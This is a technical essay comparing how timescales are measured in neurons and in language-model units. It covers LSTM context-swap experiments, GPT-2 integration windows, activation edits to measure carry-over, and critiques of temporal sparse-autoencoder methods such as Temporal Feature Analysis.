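Hagemann, Kehl and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic timescales of spiking activity in humans during wakefulness and sleep*, measured the combined activity of neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 24 people with epilepsy. The timescales ranged from about 10 to 700 milliseconds, with a median of 54. The same method gave medians of 215 milliseconds for macaque prefrontal cortex and 553 for rat hippocampus. The true difference between species may be smaller, because the patients were resting and usually on medication, while the animals were doing tasks. In six patients recorded during sleep, timescales were longest in slow-wave sleep, so a circuit's timescale isn't fixed.

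### A slow unit or a slow input

The derivation above assumes that the outside input is uncorrelated over time. Text breaks this assumption because its topic and language persist. Suppose a unit keeps a fraction $m$ of its value at each token and adds an input $x_t$, which has a correlation $\rho$ between successive tokens:

$$y_t = m\,y_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is random. Eliminating $x_t$ gives

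$$y_t = (m+\rho)\,y_{t-1} - m\rho\,y_{t-2} + e_t$$

Swapping $m$ and $\rho$ leaves this equation unchanged. A unit that keeps half its value and receives a slow input with $\rho = 0.9$ therefore has the same autocorrelation as one that keeps 90% of its value and receives a faster input with $\rho = 0.5$. At long lags, both autocorrelations decay with a timescale of 9.5 tokens. This timescale comes from the text in the first case and from the unit in the second, but we could not tell the two cases apart from data on the unit alone, however much we had.

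In a transformer, a unit can look slow even if the input has no slow structure. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies six attention heads (separate attention computations within a layer) whose weights on earlier tokens decay exponentially over about 50 tokens. If a unit received its input through such weights, its value would be roughly

$$y_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} 0.98^{\,j}\,x_{t-j} = 0.98\,y_{t-1} + x_t$$

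The right-hand side is the update of a recurrent cell with a forget gate of 0.98. Recordings of the transformer unit and the recurrent cell would be identical, with a timescale of 49.5 tokens, although the transformer recomputes the whole sum at each token.

One way neuroscientists have tried to remove the input's contribution is to compare a changing stimulus with a constant one. Rudelt, González Marx and colleagues (2023), in *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system*, compared neural activity when mice watched a natural film with activity when they watched a grey screen. The median timescales were similar, so the slow content of the film probably wasn't their source. They attribute the timescales mostly to the network, which leaves open how much each neuron contributes. The nearest equivalent to a grey screen for a language model is a text of random tokens.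 This would remove slowly changing subject matter, but the attention heads in GPT-2 could still make a unit look slow.

Another approach is to repeat the same film many times. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* measures the intrinsic correlation between a neuron's spike counts in two time bins across repeats. Because the film is the same each time, only the neuron's variation between repeats contributes. A deterministic language model has no such variation, so the measure is undefined for it.

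The third approach is an autoregressive model, which predicts activity from its own past, with task variables added. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024) explains that such models can separate intrinsic timescales from *response timescales*, which come from stimuli and tasks. The two aren't correlated within single neurons, so one can't be used in place of the other. In the example above, with $m = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a regression on $y_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ recovers the history weight of 0.5. If the analyst leaves out $x_t$, the estimate rises to 0.97.

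This is the same regression with context and history terms, and it has the same weakness. Any part of the input that the analyst measures badly will inflate the history weight. Hagemann and colleagues also conclude that it is hard to distinguish slow cells, slow input and slow networks from observations alone.

### The same words after different earlier texts

Chien and colleagues changed the earlier text instead of modelling the input. They gave language models the same words after different openings and measured how long each unit's values continued to differ. They adapted the method from a brain study by Chien and Honey, in which two groups of people followed the same part of a story after different beginnings. Higher-order brain regions took longer to reach the same response in both groups.

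They tested two LSTMs that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. One predicts words and has two layers of 650 units, and the other predicts characters and has three layers of 1,024. The texts were 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". The second part, always longer than 25 words, was the shared text. It followed either its real first part or a first part taken at random from elsewhere in the novel. They used 30 random first parts for the word model and 25 for the character model.

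For each unit in the top layer, they computed the absolute difference between the two conditions at every shared word and averaged it over the trials. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to these averages and defined the unit's timescale as the number of words it took for the difference to fall by half. If the decay is exponential, this timescale is about 69% of the time the difference takes to fall to 37% of its starting value.

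As printed, the criterion's formula sets the target at $(Y(0)-Y(24))/2$, where $Y(0)$ and $Y(24)$ are the differences at the first and 25th shared words. That is the halfway point only if the difference has disappeared by the 25th word. For a unit that starts at 1 and is still at 0.4, the target would be 0.3 instead of 0.7. The formula may be a misprint, but if the analysis used it, the timescales of the most persistent units are too long.

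In most units, the effect of the opening text faded quickly. In the word model, about 70% of the 635 units with a usable curve had timescales under 3 words. About 13% had timescales over 7 words, and some still differed strongly after 20 words. In the character model, over 63% had timescales under 3 characters and fewer than 15% had timescales over 10. The slowest unit took 50 characters to lose half its difference. In both models, the higher layers as a whole converged more slowly than the lower ones.

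Earlier research had identified the roles of a few units in the word model. One tracks sentence structure, and its timescale was about 7 words. Two others track whether a subject is singular or plural, sometimes across many words, yet their timescales were only about 3 words. This is probably because the timescale is an average over the sentences tested. When ", and" starts a new clause, the old subject may no longer be relevant to the unit.

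The ranking of units was fairly stable. Timescales from *Anna Karenina* correlated at 0.82 with timescales from Wikipedia sentences. Within Wikipedia, timescales from sentences split after the 15th token correlated at 0.83 with those from sentences split at ", and". But when a full stop separated the earlier text from the later text, most timescales were close to zero. A unit's timescale therefore depends partly on the boundary between the texts, and anyone reporting one should say where the earlier text ended.

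Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real opening instead of replacing it. Most units' timescales stayed about the same, which suggests that these units mainly retain which words occurred. A small group of units, almost all of them slow, had longer timescales when the opening was replaced than when it was shuffled. Those units seem to need a coherent sentence to hold information for long.

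Chien and colleagues separately removed two groups of slow units from the word model: nine "controller" units, which were densely connected to one another, and ten "integrator" units, which had the longest timescales in the network. Removing the controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word much more than removing random units. Removing the integrators did less damage than removing random units overall, but slightly more at the last word of a sentence, where earlier words should matter most. The integrator result fits their long timescales, but the effect was small (about a third of a standard deviation). Chien and colleagues had selected the controllers for their connections, so removing them reveals little about the effect of timescale.

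They then trained a smaller LSTM and a GRU, another kind of recurrent network. Both again had a small minority of slow units. In the original word model, slow units had a modest tendency to have more strong connections ($r = 0.31$), but this tendency didn't appear in either new network. The distribution of timescales may therefore generalise better than the roles of the slow units.

Nobody seems to have repeated this unit-by-unit experiment on a transformer in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), which measured how attention depends on the distance between tokens. It averaged over many orderings of the same sequence to reduce the effect of the tokens' meanings. Training usually shortened the time constants to between 2 and 4 tokens. These measurements describe where attention goes, but a unit's value also depends on the information attention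 retrieves and on the layers below.

Repeating the experiment on a transformer would need openings with the same number of tokens, so that the shared words keep the same positions. The researcher should also look at the whole curve instead of a single half-time, because attention can retrieve an old word at any moment. For example, the difference might disappear for 50 tokens and return when a pronoun refers to someone in the opening. Chien and colleagues excluded units whose difference grew after the shared text began, which makes sense for a decay curve but could remove the most interesting units of a transformer.

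### Integration windows in the auditory cortex

Neuroscientists have used a similar experiment to measure a neuron's *integration window*, the stretch of time within which a stimulus can affect its response. In *Multiscale integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues (2020) developed a method for measuring integration windows with electrodes implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients. They found that the windows increase three-fold up the hierarchy of the auditory cortex.

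Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window*, applied the method to single neurons and small groups of neurons in ferrets. They cut natural sounds into segments and played them in two orders, so each segment had different neighbours. If a segment is longer than a neuron's window, at some moment the window contains only that segment, and the response at that moment should be the same in both orders. If the segment is shorter, its neighbours always affect the response.

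Sabat and colleagues correlated the responses in the two orders across all segments of the same length, at each moment after segment onset. They compared the result with a noise ceiling, the correlation between two repeats of the same order. Nearly every sound-responsive unit reached its ceiling for some segment length. Among 345 units, integration windows ranged from about 15 to 150 milliseconds, with medians of 31 milliseconds in the primary auditory cortex and 54 outside it. The windows barely changed when the sounds were stretched or compressed by a factor of two, so each neuron seems to integrate over a fixed time.

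For a unit in a deterministic language model, the correlation needs no noise ceiling. A researcher could give each of many passages two different openings, then correlate the unit's values at, for example, the tenth shared word across passages. The openings should vary from passage to passage, because a correlation, like signal power, doesn't reflect a constant difference in the unit's values between the two sets of openings.

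### Integration windows in transformers

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured integration windows by changing one word at a time. They ran the smallest version of GPT-2 on 600-word passages without punctuation or capitals. They replaced a word with one of the five alternatives that another model considered most probable, and recorded how much each unit's value changed at later positions. If the replaced word is at position $k$, the window is

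$$\theta(\Delta) = \text{average of } \left|\,a_{k+\Delta} - a^{*}_{k+\Delta}\,\right|$$

where $a$ is the unit's value in the original text, $a^{*}$ its value in the changed text and $\Delta$ the distance in words. They divided this by $\theta(0)$ so that every window starts at 1.

The best simple description was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

$$\theta_{\text{norm}}(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

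Here $a$ and $b$ set the rates of decay, and $c$ is the power law's share. The median $c$ rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh. The median $b$ fell from 4.4 in layer 2 to 0.7 in layer 6, so the exponential part's timescale grew from about a quarter of a word to 1.4 words.

A power law has a much longer tail. With $c = 0.27$ and $a = 0.5$, close to the medians in the last two layers, a word still has about 2.7% of its initial effect 99 words later, when the exponential part is close to zero. No single timescale describes such a window, so fitting one exponential would miss most of the long-range influence.

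LLaMA, a much larger model, also shifted towards power-law decay in later layers. In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat apart from a peak at distance zero. The architecture therefore allows all earlier words equal influence, and the decay results from training.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere then joined five unrelated 12-word sentences, again without punctuation. In later layers of GPT-2, a word had less influence across a sentence boundary than within a sentence, even at the same distance in words, but the first layer showed almost no such difference. The later units thus follow the structure of the text, unlike the ferret neurons, whose windows stayed fixed when the sounds changed speed. Paragraph boundaries had no greater effect than sentence boundaries, but ChatGPT wrote the test paragraphs, and the topic didn't always change between them.

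Changing one word and replacing a whole opening can give different rates of decay. Suppose a unit adds up independent contributions from earlier words, with weight $1/(j+1)$ for the word $j$ places back. If one word is changed, the effect 100 words later is about 1% of its initial size. If that word and everything before it are replaced, the typical difference 100 words later is still about 8% of its initial size, because many distant words each contribute a little. With exponential weights, both experiments would give the same rate of decay.

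### What changing the text can't separate

Replacing the earlier text changes the unit's own past too, so the experiment only separates the current words from everything earlier. Consider two recurrent cells:

$$A_t = 0.9\,A_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad B_t = A_{t-1}$$

Cell A keeps 90% of its value at each step, while cell B keeps none of its own and copies A's value from the step before. When two texts open differently and then continue with the same tokens, the difference in either cell shrinks by 10% per shared token. Changing the opening therefore gives both cells the same timescale, even though only A retains its own earlier value.

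GPT-2's integration windows extend over many words, but its MLP neurons can't affect their own later values on a fixed text because it is a standard transformer. A long integration window is therefore not evidence of carry-over.

### Setting the unit's earlier value by hand

To measure carry-over, the researcher changes the unit's value at one token and leaves the text alone:

1. Run the model on a fixed text and record the unit's value $y_t$ at every token.
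2. Run it again on the same tokens. At token $s$ only, add an amount $\delta$ to the unit's value, and let the model compute everything afterwards as usual.
3. Record the new values $y'_t$ and compute the fraction of the change that is left $k$ tokens later:

$$\kappa_k = \frac{y'_{s+k} - y_{s+k}}{\delta}$$

4. Repeat this at many tokens in many texts, with changes of different sizes in both directions.

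For the two cells above, $\kappa_k$ is $0.9^k$ for A and zero for B. In a unit that latches, a small change may die out because the unit returns to its "on" value, while a change large enough to switch it off may last until something switches it on again. The changed values should be values the unit has on real text, since a model may respond strangely to values it never produces.

The procedure needs only ordinary tools for editing activations, but nobody seems to have published $\kappa_k$ for the individual units of a language model. The expected results below follow from the update equations.

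In an LSTM, the researcher adds $\delta$ to the cell's value $c_s$ and recomputes the layer's outputs at that token. If the cell's value affected its later values only through the forget gate, $\kappa_k$ would be the product of the forget gates at the next $k$ tokens. With gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, $\kappa_1$, $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_3$ would be 0.9, 0.81 and 0.081. Feedback through the layer's outputs can make the measured $\kappa_k$ higher or lower. Subtracting the product of the gates recorded in the first run from the measured $\kappa_k$ gives the size of the feedback's effect. A state value in Mamba-2 has no such feedback within its layer, so its $\kappa_k$ should equal the product of the decay factors whatever the size of $\delta$.

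**A transformer neuron.** On a fixed text, $\kappa_k$ should be exactly zero for every $k \ge 1$. Small differences can come from rounding if the two runs add numbers in a different order. Larger ones suggest a mistake, such as code that also changes the neuron at later tokens. Code that changes nothing also produces a zero, so the researcher can check whether units at later tokens change in the layers above, as they usually should. For an SAE feature, the researcher has to make the change at the feature's own layer.

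If a transformer continues the text itself, a neuron can affect its own later values by making some tokens more likely. Suppose the French neuron has a value of 8 on French words and 1 on English ones, and raising it at one token increases the chance that the next word is French from 10% to 30%. Its average value at the next word rises from 1.7 to 3.1. A single continuation is too random to show this, so the researcher has to average over many continuations with and without the change.

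Replaying a continuation shows whether the change affected the neuron's later values through the generated text or through the network's internal state. The researcher feeds the text generated after the change back into the model as fixed input, without changing the neuron. In a standard transformer, the neuron's later values will be the same as during generation, because the change affected them only through the tokens. In a recurrent network, any difference between the two runs comes from the internal state.

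### How much of the earlier text's effect passes through the unit

Researchers can combine the two experiments. They first run the model on the same words after opening 1 and after opening 2, and record the total difference in the unit's value at each shared word. They then repeat the run with opening 1, but at its last token they set the unit to the value it had at the end of opening 2. Any change in the unit's value at the shared words, compared with the first run of opening 1, is due to the unit's own earlier value.

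Suppose a cell has a value of 6 at the end of opening 1 and 2 at the end of opening 2, and its forget gate is 0.9 at each of the next five shared tokens. Transplanting the 2 into opening 1 changes the cell's value at the fifth token by $4 \times 0.9^5 \approx 2.4$, if the cell's feedback through the layer is negligible. If the total difference between the openings is 3.0 there, the cell's own past accounts for about 80% of it, and the rest arrived by other routes. An MLP neuron's own past accounts for none of the difference in a standard transformer. The percentage is only a rough guide in a strongly nonlinear network, because the effect of the unit's value can depend on the other values in the layer. Transplanting the value from opening 1 into opening 2 as well shows how much this dependence matters.

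The table lists what each manipulation isolates.

| Manipulation | What stays the same | Source of any difference in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the current token | Earlier text and the unit's earlier value | Current token |
| Replace the earlier text | Current words | Everything earlier, including the unit's own past |
| Change one earlier word | All other words | That word, by any route |
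| Set the unit's earlier value on a fixed text | All tokens | Carry-over inside the network |
| Transplant the unit's value from another opening | All tokens | The part of the opening's effect that passes through the unit |
| Set the unit's earlier value during generation | Text up to that point | Carry-over inside the network or through generated tokens |
| Replay the generated text without the change | All tokens, including the generated ones | Compared with generation, carry-over inside the network only |

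## Splitting a whole layer's activity into a predictable part and a new part

Most work on how a language model's activity depends on its past has used a whole layer, meaning every number in the residual stream at one depth, instead of a single unit. Attention lets a position draw on everything at earlier positions, so a French feature's value may depend more on earlier topic or punctuation directions than on the same feature's earlier value. An SAE feature is also zero at most tokens, so its own past values carry little information. Lubana and colleagues add an argument from neuroscience, where researchers who recorded many neurons at once often found structure in the joint activity that they could not see in any single neuron.

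The drawback is that a measurement of the whole layer doesn't show which units produced it. Luo and colleagues point out that two texts can show the same layer-wide correlation over time even when different features produce it.

### How much of a token's activity the earlier tokens span

The figure of up to 80% of variance from the previous 500 tokens comes from a projection. Write $x_t$ for the layer's activity at token $t$, a list of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B. For each text, Lubana and colleagues take the activity at the preceding $w$ tokens and find the weighted sum of those $w$ lists that comes closest to $x_t$. They do this for many texts, after subtracting the average activity, and divide the variance of the closest sums by the variance of the real values:

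$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{\sum_d \mathrm{var}(\hat x_{t,d})}{\sum_d \mathrm{var}(x_{t,d})}$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the closest sum and $d$ runs over the 2,304 numbers.

This is much easier than prediction because the procedure uses $x_t$ itself to choose new weights at every token. If a layer had only two units, any two earlier activations that weren't multiples of each other would span every possible value, so the projection would explain 100% of the variance even if the next activation were random. With 500 earlier activations and 2,304 dimensions, a vector in a random direction would have about 22% of its squared length inside the span. This chance level is higher if the activity favours some directions, as real activity does. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their curve, and the distance between the two, rather than the 80% itself, measures the dependence on earlier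 text.

Two other measurements concern whether the activity is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties are the same at every position in a text. The first counts the directions in use. If a share $s_i$ of the average squared length lies in direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of directions is 10 when ten directions have equal shares, and about 1.2 when one direction has 90% and another has 10%. Lubana and colleagues estimated this number at each position across many texts, and it rose steadily from the start of the text. For comparison, they shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the activations but destroys their order. In the shuffled data, the number stayed nearly constant.

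The second measurement, the similarity between activations 5 to 20 tokens apart, also changed with position. Its surrogate replaces every similarity at a given lag with the average for that lag, so the surrogate can't vary with position.

Both surrogates are flat by construction, so the comparison supports only the conclusion that the real activity is not stationary. This is expected, because the model has processed one word at the first position and 500 at the last. The second surrogate keeps the average correlation at each lag, so comparing the real activity with it can't show whether those correlations come from slowly changing subject matter or something else.

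### Why ordinary SAEs treat tokens as independent

Write $z_t$ for an SAE's feature values at token $t$ and $D$ for its dictionary of directions. Training a standard SAE minimises

$$\sum_t \Big[\, \|x_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda\,R(z_t) \,\Big]$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $R$ penalises active features. Lubana and colleagues read this as a search for the most probable feature values under a prior belief about them. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the corresponding prior is a product:

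$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Under a prior of this form, the values at one token carry no information about those at the next, so the training objective doesn't reward continuity. For example, one French feature that stays on for 40 tokens gets the same penalty as 40 different features that are each on for one token, if their values are equal.

The argument applies less strictly to some SAE designs than to others. TopK SAEs allow exactly $K$ active features at each token, which fits the product form. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number of active features per token across a batch, so a token that uses many features leaves fewer for the other tokens. Lubana and colleagues obtain independence for BatchTopK by turning this shared limit into a penalty summed over tokens.

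An SAE's features can be correlated across tokens even if its prior assumes they are independent, because the features must also reconstruct the residual stream. If the French direction is present in the residual stream at 40 tokens in a row, the SAE will usually activate the French feature at all 40.

Fixing the number of active features causes a more direct problem. Lubana and colleagues prove that if nearby activations vary in more dimensions than the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of features, even for almost identical activations. A feature could turn off in the middle of a French paragraph because another feature replaced it, even though the language model's own activity hardly changed. A regression on that feature would underestimate how persistent the underlying signal is, so anyone fitting history terms to SAE features should compare each feature's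 activity with the strength of its direction in the residual stream.

### Temporal Feature Analysis, step by step

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, that splits the activity at each token in two:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The "predictable" part of the layer's activity comes from earlier activity, and the "novel" part is what the current token adds.

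1. Convert every activation into feature values, $u_t = \varphi(D^{\top} x_t)$, with a linear map and a function that sets negative results to zero.
2. Compare $u_t$ with each of $u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}$, using a small attention layer trained for the purpose. Good matches get large weights, and the weights sum to 1.
3. Combine the earlier values with these weights into a direction, and project $x_t$ onto it. The result is the predictable part, $D z_{p,t}$.
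4. Subtract it and pass the remainder through an ordinary SAE step, $z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$, where $\sigma$ keeps only the largest values.

Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda\,R(z_{n,t})$$

The limit on active features applies only to the new part. The predictable part may use any number of features, although in practice it uses few independent directions. In the texts that Lubana and colleagues examined, the effective number of directions was 20 to 30 for the predictable part and roughly 400 for the new part.

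The method was trained on a billion tokens of activity from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and tested on stories, web text and code. It reconstructed the activity about as well as the best ordinary SAE, explaining 73% to 79% of the variance.

### Most of the size but little of the variance

The two parts contribute very differently to that result.

| Text | Predictable part's share of the norm | Variance explained by the predictable part alone | Variance explained by the new part alone |
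|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web text | 81% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 74% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The norm is the length of the list of numbers when we treat it as an arrow. A part with three quarters of the length can explain only about a seventh of the variance because length includes whatever stays the same from token to token, and variance doesn't. For example, a layer with two units might have the values (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1) at four tokens. If the predictable part is (10, 0) at every token, the new part alternates between (0, 1) and (0, −1). The predictable part is ten times as long as the new part, but it never varies, so the new part explains all of the variance.

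Squared error does count a missing constant, so it again ranks the parts by size. In the example, leaving out the predictable part gives a squared error of 100 per token, and leaving out the new part gives 1. In Gemma-2-2B, the normalised squared error was about 0.5 for the predictable part alone and about 4 for the new part alone. The real predictable part isn't constant, but these numbers suggest that a large share of it changes little.

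The 80% share of the norm is a share of length, so its agreement with the projection's 80% of variance, which Lubana and colleagues note, means little. The values of 0.11 to 0.17 are a closer counterpart to the projection's result, and they are much lower. The projection had up to 500 free weights at each token, whereas here one trained attention layer supplies the weights for all texts.

The split also depends on how the two parts are trained, so it isn't a fixed property of the language model. When Lubana and colleagues trained a version with no new part, the predictable part explained 0.29 to 0.40 of the variance, more than twice as much as when the two were trained together. The two parts compete during training, with the new part dominant early and the predictable part usually dominant later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new part sometimes became dominant again, which made the predictable part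 useless until the researchers changed the rule for choosing active features. In a deeper layer of the same model, the predictable part never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed for the next prediction, though differences in training could also contribute.

### Slow signals, story events and misleading sentences

To test whether the predictable part captures slow signals, Lubana and colleagues split the layer's activity over a story into slow and fast components with a Fourier transform, which expresses a series as a sum of waves. They counted a wave as slow if it takes 20 tokens or more per cycle, which puts the cut-off at a tenth of the highest frequency the series can contain. They then compared each set of features with each component, using a score that is high when the same pairs of tokens are similar in the features and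 in the component.

| Features | Similarity to the slow component | Similarity to the fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but the method would tend to produce it regardless of how the language model works, because a weighted average over many earlier tokens usually changes slowly. A fair control would train the same attention layer on activity with no slow component and check whether its output still changes slowly.

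The next test used 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event, which GPT-5 wrote and labelled. The predictable features were much more similar for two tokens in the same event than for two tokens in different events, while ordinary SAEs and the new part showed little similarity in either case. But tokens in the same event are also closer together, and an average over the past will be similar at neighbouring tokens even in a story without events. Comparing pairs at the same distance, some within an event and some across a boundary, would separate the effect of events from the effect of distance. Block patterns in the similarity maps do seem to follow the event boundaries, which favours the event explanation.

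Garden-path sentences mislead the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", the first three words look like a noun phrase, but "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 50 such sentences and an unambiguous version of each, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the features over the subject, verb and object, then measured how similar the averages were. For the predictable part, the similarities were nearly the same in ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, but for ordinary SAEs and the new part they differed a lot. Clustering the tokens by their predictable features also grouped words according to the correct reading.

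They conclude that the predictable part captures the correct parse. I think the evidence is weaker than that. Gemma-2-2B processes text from left to right, so its activity at "man" cannot depend on whether the sentence continues with "the boat" or "walked home". Features that were insensitive to grammar would also have the same similarities in both versions of a sentence.

In a further experiment, the model read a random walk of 500 tokens over nine words arranged in a three-by-three grid, where each word could be followed only by its neighbours. For four of the nine words, replacing the final token's representation with the word's predictable features changed the model's next prediction to that word's neighbours. Using the new part instead also worked for two of those four. The predictable features therefore include some information that the model uses, but the edit was made at the current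 token, so the experiment doesn't test whether the past has any effect.

### A sequence of coin tosses would count as predictable

The method uses the current activation both to decide which earlier activations to combine (step 2) and to set the size of the result (step 3), so the predictable part is not a forecast from earlier activations alone.

Suppose a coin toss determines whether the layer's activity is (1, 0) or (0, 1) at each token. Earlier tosses don't help predict the next one, so the best possible forecast is always (0.5, 0.5), which explains none of the variance. But once both values have occurred, Temporal Feature Analysis can match the current activation to an earlier identical one and reproduce it exactly. From then on, it would assign all of the activity to the predictable part and none to the new part. "Expressible in terms of earlier activity" would therefore be more accurate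 than "predictable".

A small change would turn the method into a forecast. The query would come from the activation at token $t-1$, and the size of the result would be set without using $x_t$. The variance explained would presumably fall, but it could then be compared with that of a regression on history terms.

The penalty on the new part is summed over tokens, as in an ordinary SAE, so the method also assumes, without testing, that the new features are independent over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the assumption. One could check it by measuring each new feature's autocorrelation. Values near zero would support the assumption but not prove it, because in the earlier example of a badly measured input, the regression that wrongly attributed activity to the unit's past also left uncorrelated errors. Subtracting a projection always leaves a perpendicular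 remainder, so the fact that the two parts are almost perpendicular is not independent evidence that they hold separate information.

The largest gap is that activity can be predictable from the layer's past without being carried over from it. Gemma-2-2B is a standard transformer, so on a fixed text this layer's earlier values have no effect on its later ones, however much of the later activity can be predicted from them.

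### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different route and changed what an SAE's training rewards. (The names are easy to mix up, because the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Priors in Time* calls Lubana and colleagues' method "Temporal SAE" too.)

Bhalla and colleagues assume that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for "high-level" information and leave 80% for "low-level" detail. The high-level features must reconstruct the activity as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level features then fill in the rest. An extra term in the training objective encourages the high-level features to agree at neighbouring tokens. With $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level features at a token from text $i$, and $s$ for the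 cosine similarity of two lists, half of that term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and the other half exchanges the roles of the two tokens. The term is small when a token's features resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of tokens from other texts. The comparison with other texts prevents a trivial solution. Suppose there are two texts. If the high-level features never changed at all, each token would resemble both predecessors equally and the term would contribute 0.69 per token. If each token matched its own predecessor perfectly and the other not at all, it would contribute 0.31.

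They trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and tested them on exam questions. Classifiers using the features identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, more accurately than classifiers using two kinds of ordinary SAE. Accuracy on parts of speech was about the same. The gain on subjects is informative because training never used subject labels. The gain on identifying questions is closer to what training rewarded, since neighbouring tokens usually come from the same question.

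Such an SAE computes its features from each token's activity alone, and earlier activity matters only through the choice of training pairs. When a high-level feature stays on for a paragraph, this is partly because training favoured features that do, but the reward doesn't guarantee it. When Luo and colleagues trained their own copies, persistence in the residual stream didn't clearly separate the high-level features from the low-level ones. On Pythia-160M, the high-level features made larger jumps between tokens than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11 on a scale where lower is smoother), while on Gemma-2-2B they made smaller jumps, as expected.

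### Measuring persistence one feature at a time

Luo and colleagues work with single features, which brings them closer to the regressions described earlier. They first measured how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts in the residual stream. Let $p_{j,t}$ be the strength of feature $j$'s direction at token $t$, and $f_{j,t}$ the feature's value. The persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

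$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E\big[p_{j,t+\tau} \mid f_{j,t} > 0\big] - E\big[p_{j,t}\big]}{E\big[p_{j,t} \mid f_{j,t} > 0\big] - E\big[p_{j,t}\big]}$$

where $E$ denotes an average over tokens. If the strength is 1 on average, 5 when the feature is active and 3 ten tokens later, then $R_j(10) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$.

They computed the persistence for lags of up to 512 tokens, using ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. As a control, they built documents from intact sentences taken from unrelated sources, never placing two sentences from the same source side by side, so that the documents had no continuing subject. The persistence fell roughly as a power of the lag, with an exponent of about 0.32 for real documents and about 0.9 for the shuffled ones. On those curves, the persistence at 100 tokens is 23% of its one-token value for real documents and under 2% for shuffled ones.

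The control is good evidence that the long-range persistence comes from the text. Most of it vanished in the shuffled documents, where the subject no longer continued. If something inside the model had kept a feature's direction strong regardless of what followed, the direction should have stayed strong in those documents too.

The second test is the one that added a feature's earlier value to an SAE's reconstruction, with one fitted weight per feature. The gains were real but tiny:

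| Model and SAE | Remaining error removed at lag 1 | At a longer lag | Mean weight at lag 1 | Share of weights above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 0.068 | 76% |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 0.087 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.068 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.091 | 82% |

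A Matryoshka SAE has a small dictionary nested inside a larger one. When the earlier values came from the shuffled documents, the mean weight was within 0.001 of zero and the reconstruction got very slightly worse.

These percentages are shares of the error that the SAE leaves. The BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M already explains about 93% of the variance, so removing 0.89% of the rest amounts to roughly 0.06% of the total. That is far smaller than the projection's 80%, but the two figures measure different things. The projection chooses up to 500 new weights at every token to account for the whole activation. The correction has one fixed weight per feature and can only reduce the error left by the current token's features, which already reflect most of the earlier text.

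Luo and colleagues then tested whether other features' pasts would help more. They let each earlier feature also contribute along the directions of eight others. This helped less when the eight were features that tend to be active near it than when they were the features with directions most like its own. The useful information from the past therefore lies mainly along a feature's own direction, which gives some support for using a unit's own history instead of the whole layer's.

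### A learned timescale for each feature

The Persistent SAE gives each feature $j$ a memory that keeps a fraction $d_j$ of its value at each token, and it learns $d_j$ from reconstruction alone. Most of the learned fractions are small. On Pythia-160M the median was about 0.14 and the 95th percentile about 0.46, which correspond to timescales of 0.5 and 1.3 tokens by the formula $-1/\ln d_j$. These fractions hardly changed when training started from different values. Among Luo and colleagues' examples of slow features, the highest fraction is 0.70 on Pythia-160M and 0.92 on Gemma-2-2B, which correspond to about 3 and 12 tokens, roughly the length of a phrase or a sentence.

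Larger models had somewhat longer timescales. Across seven Pythia models, the median fraction rose from 0.125 in the smallest to 0.338 in the largest, which still corresponds to a timescale of less than one token. The ranking of features seems sound, because features with larger fractions also had higher $R_j(\tau)$ at every lag.

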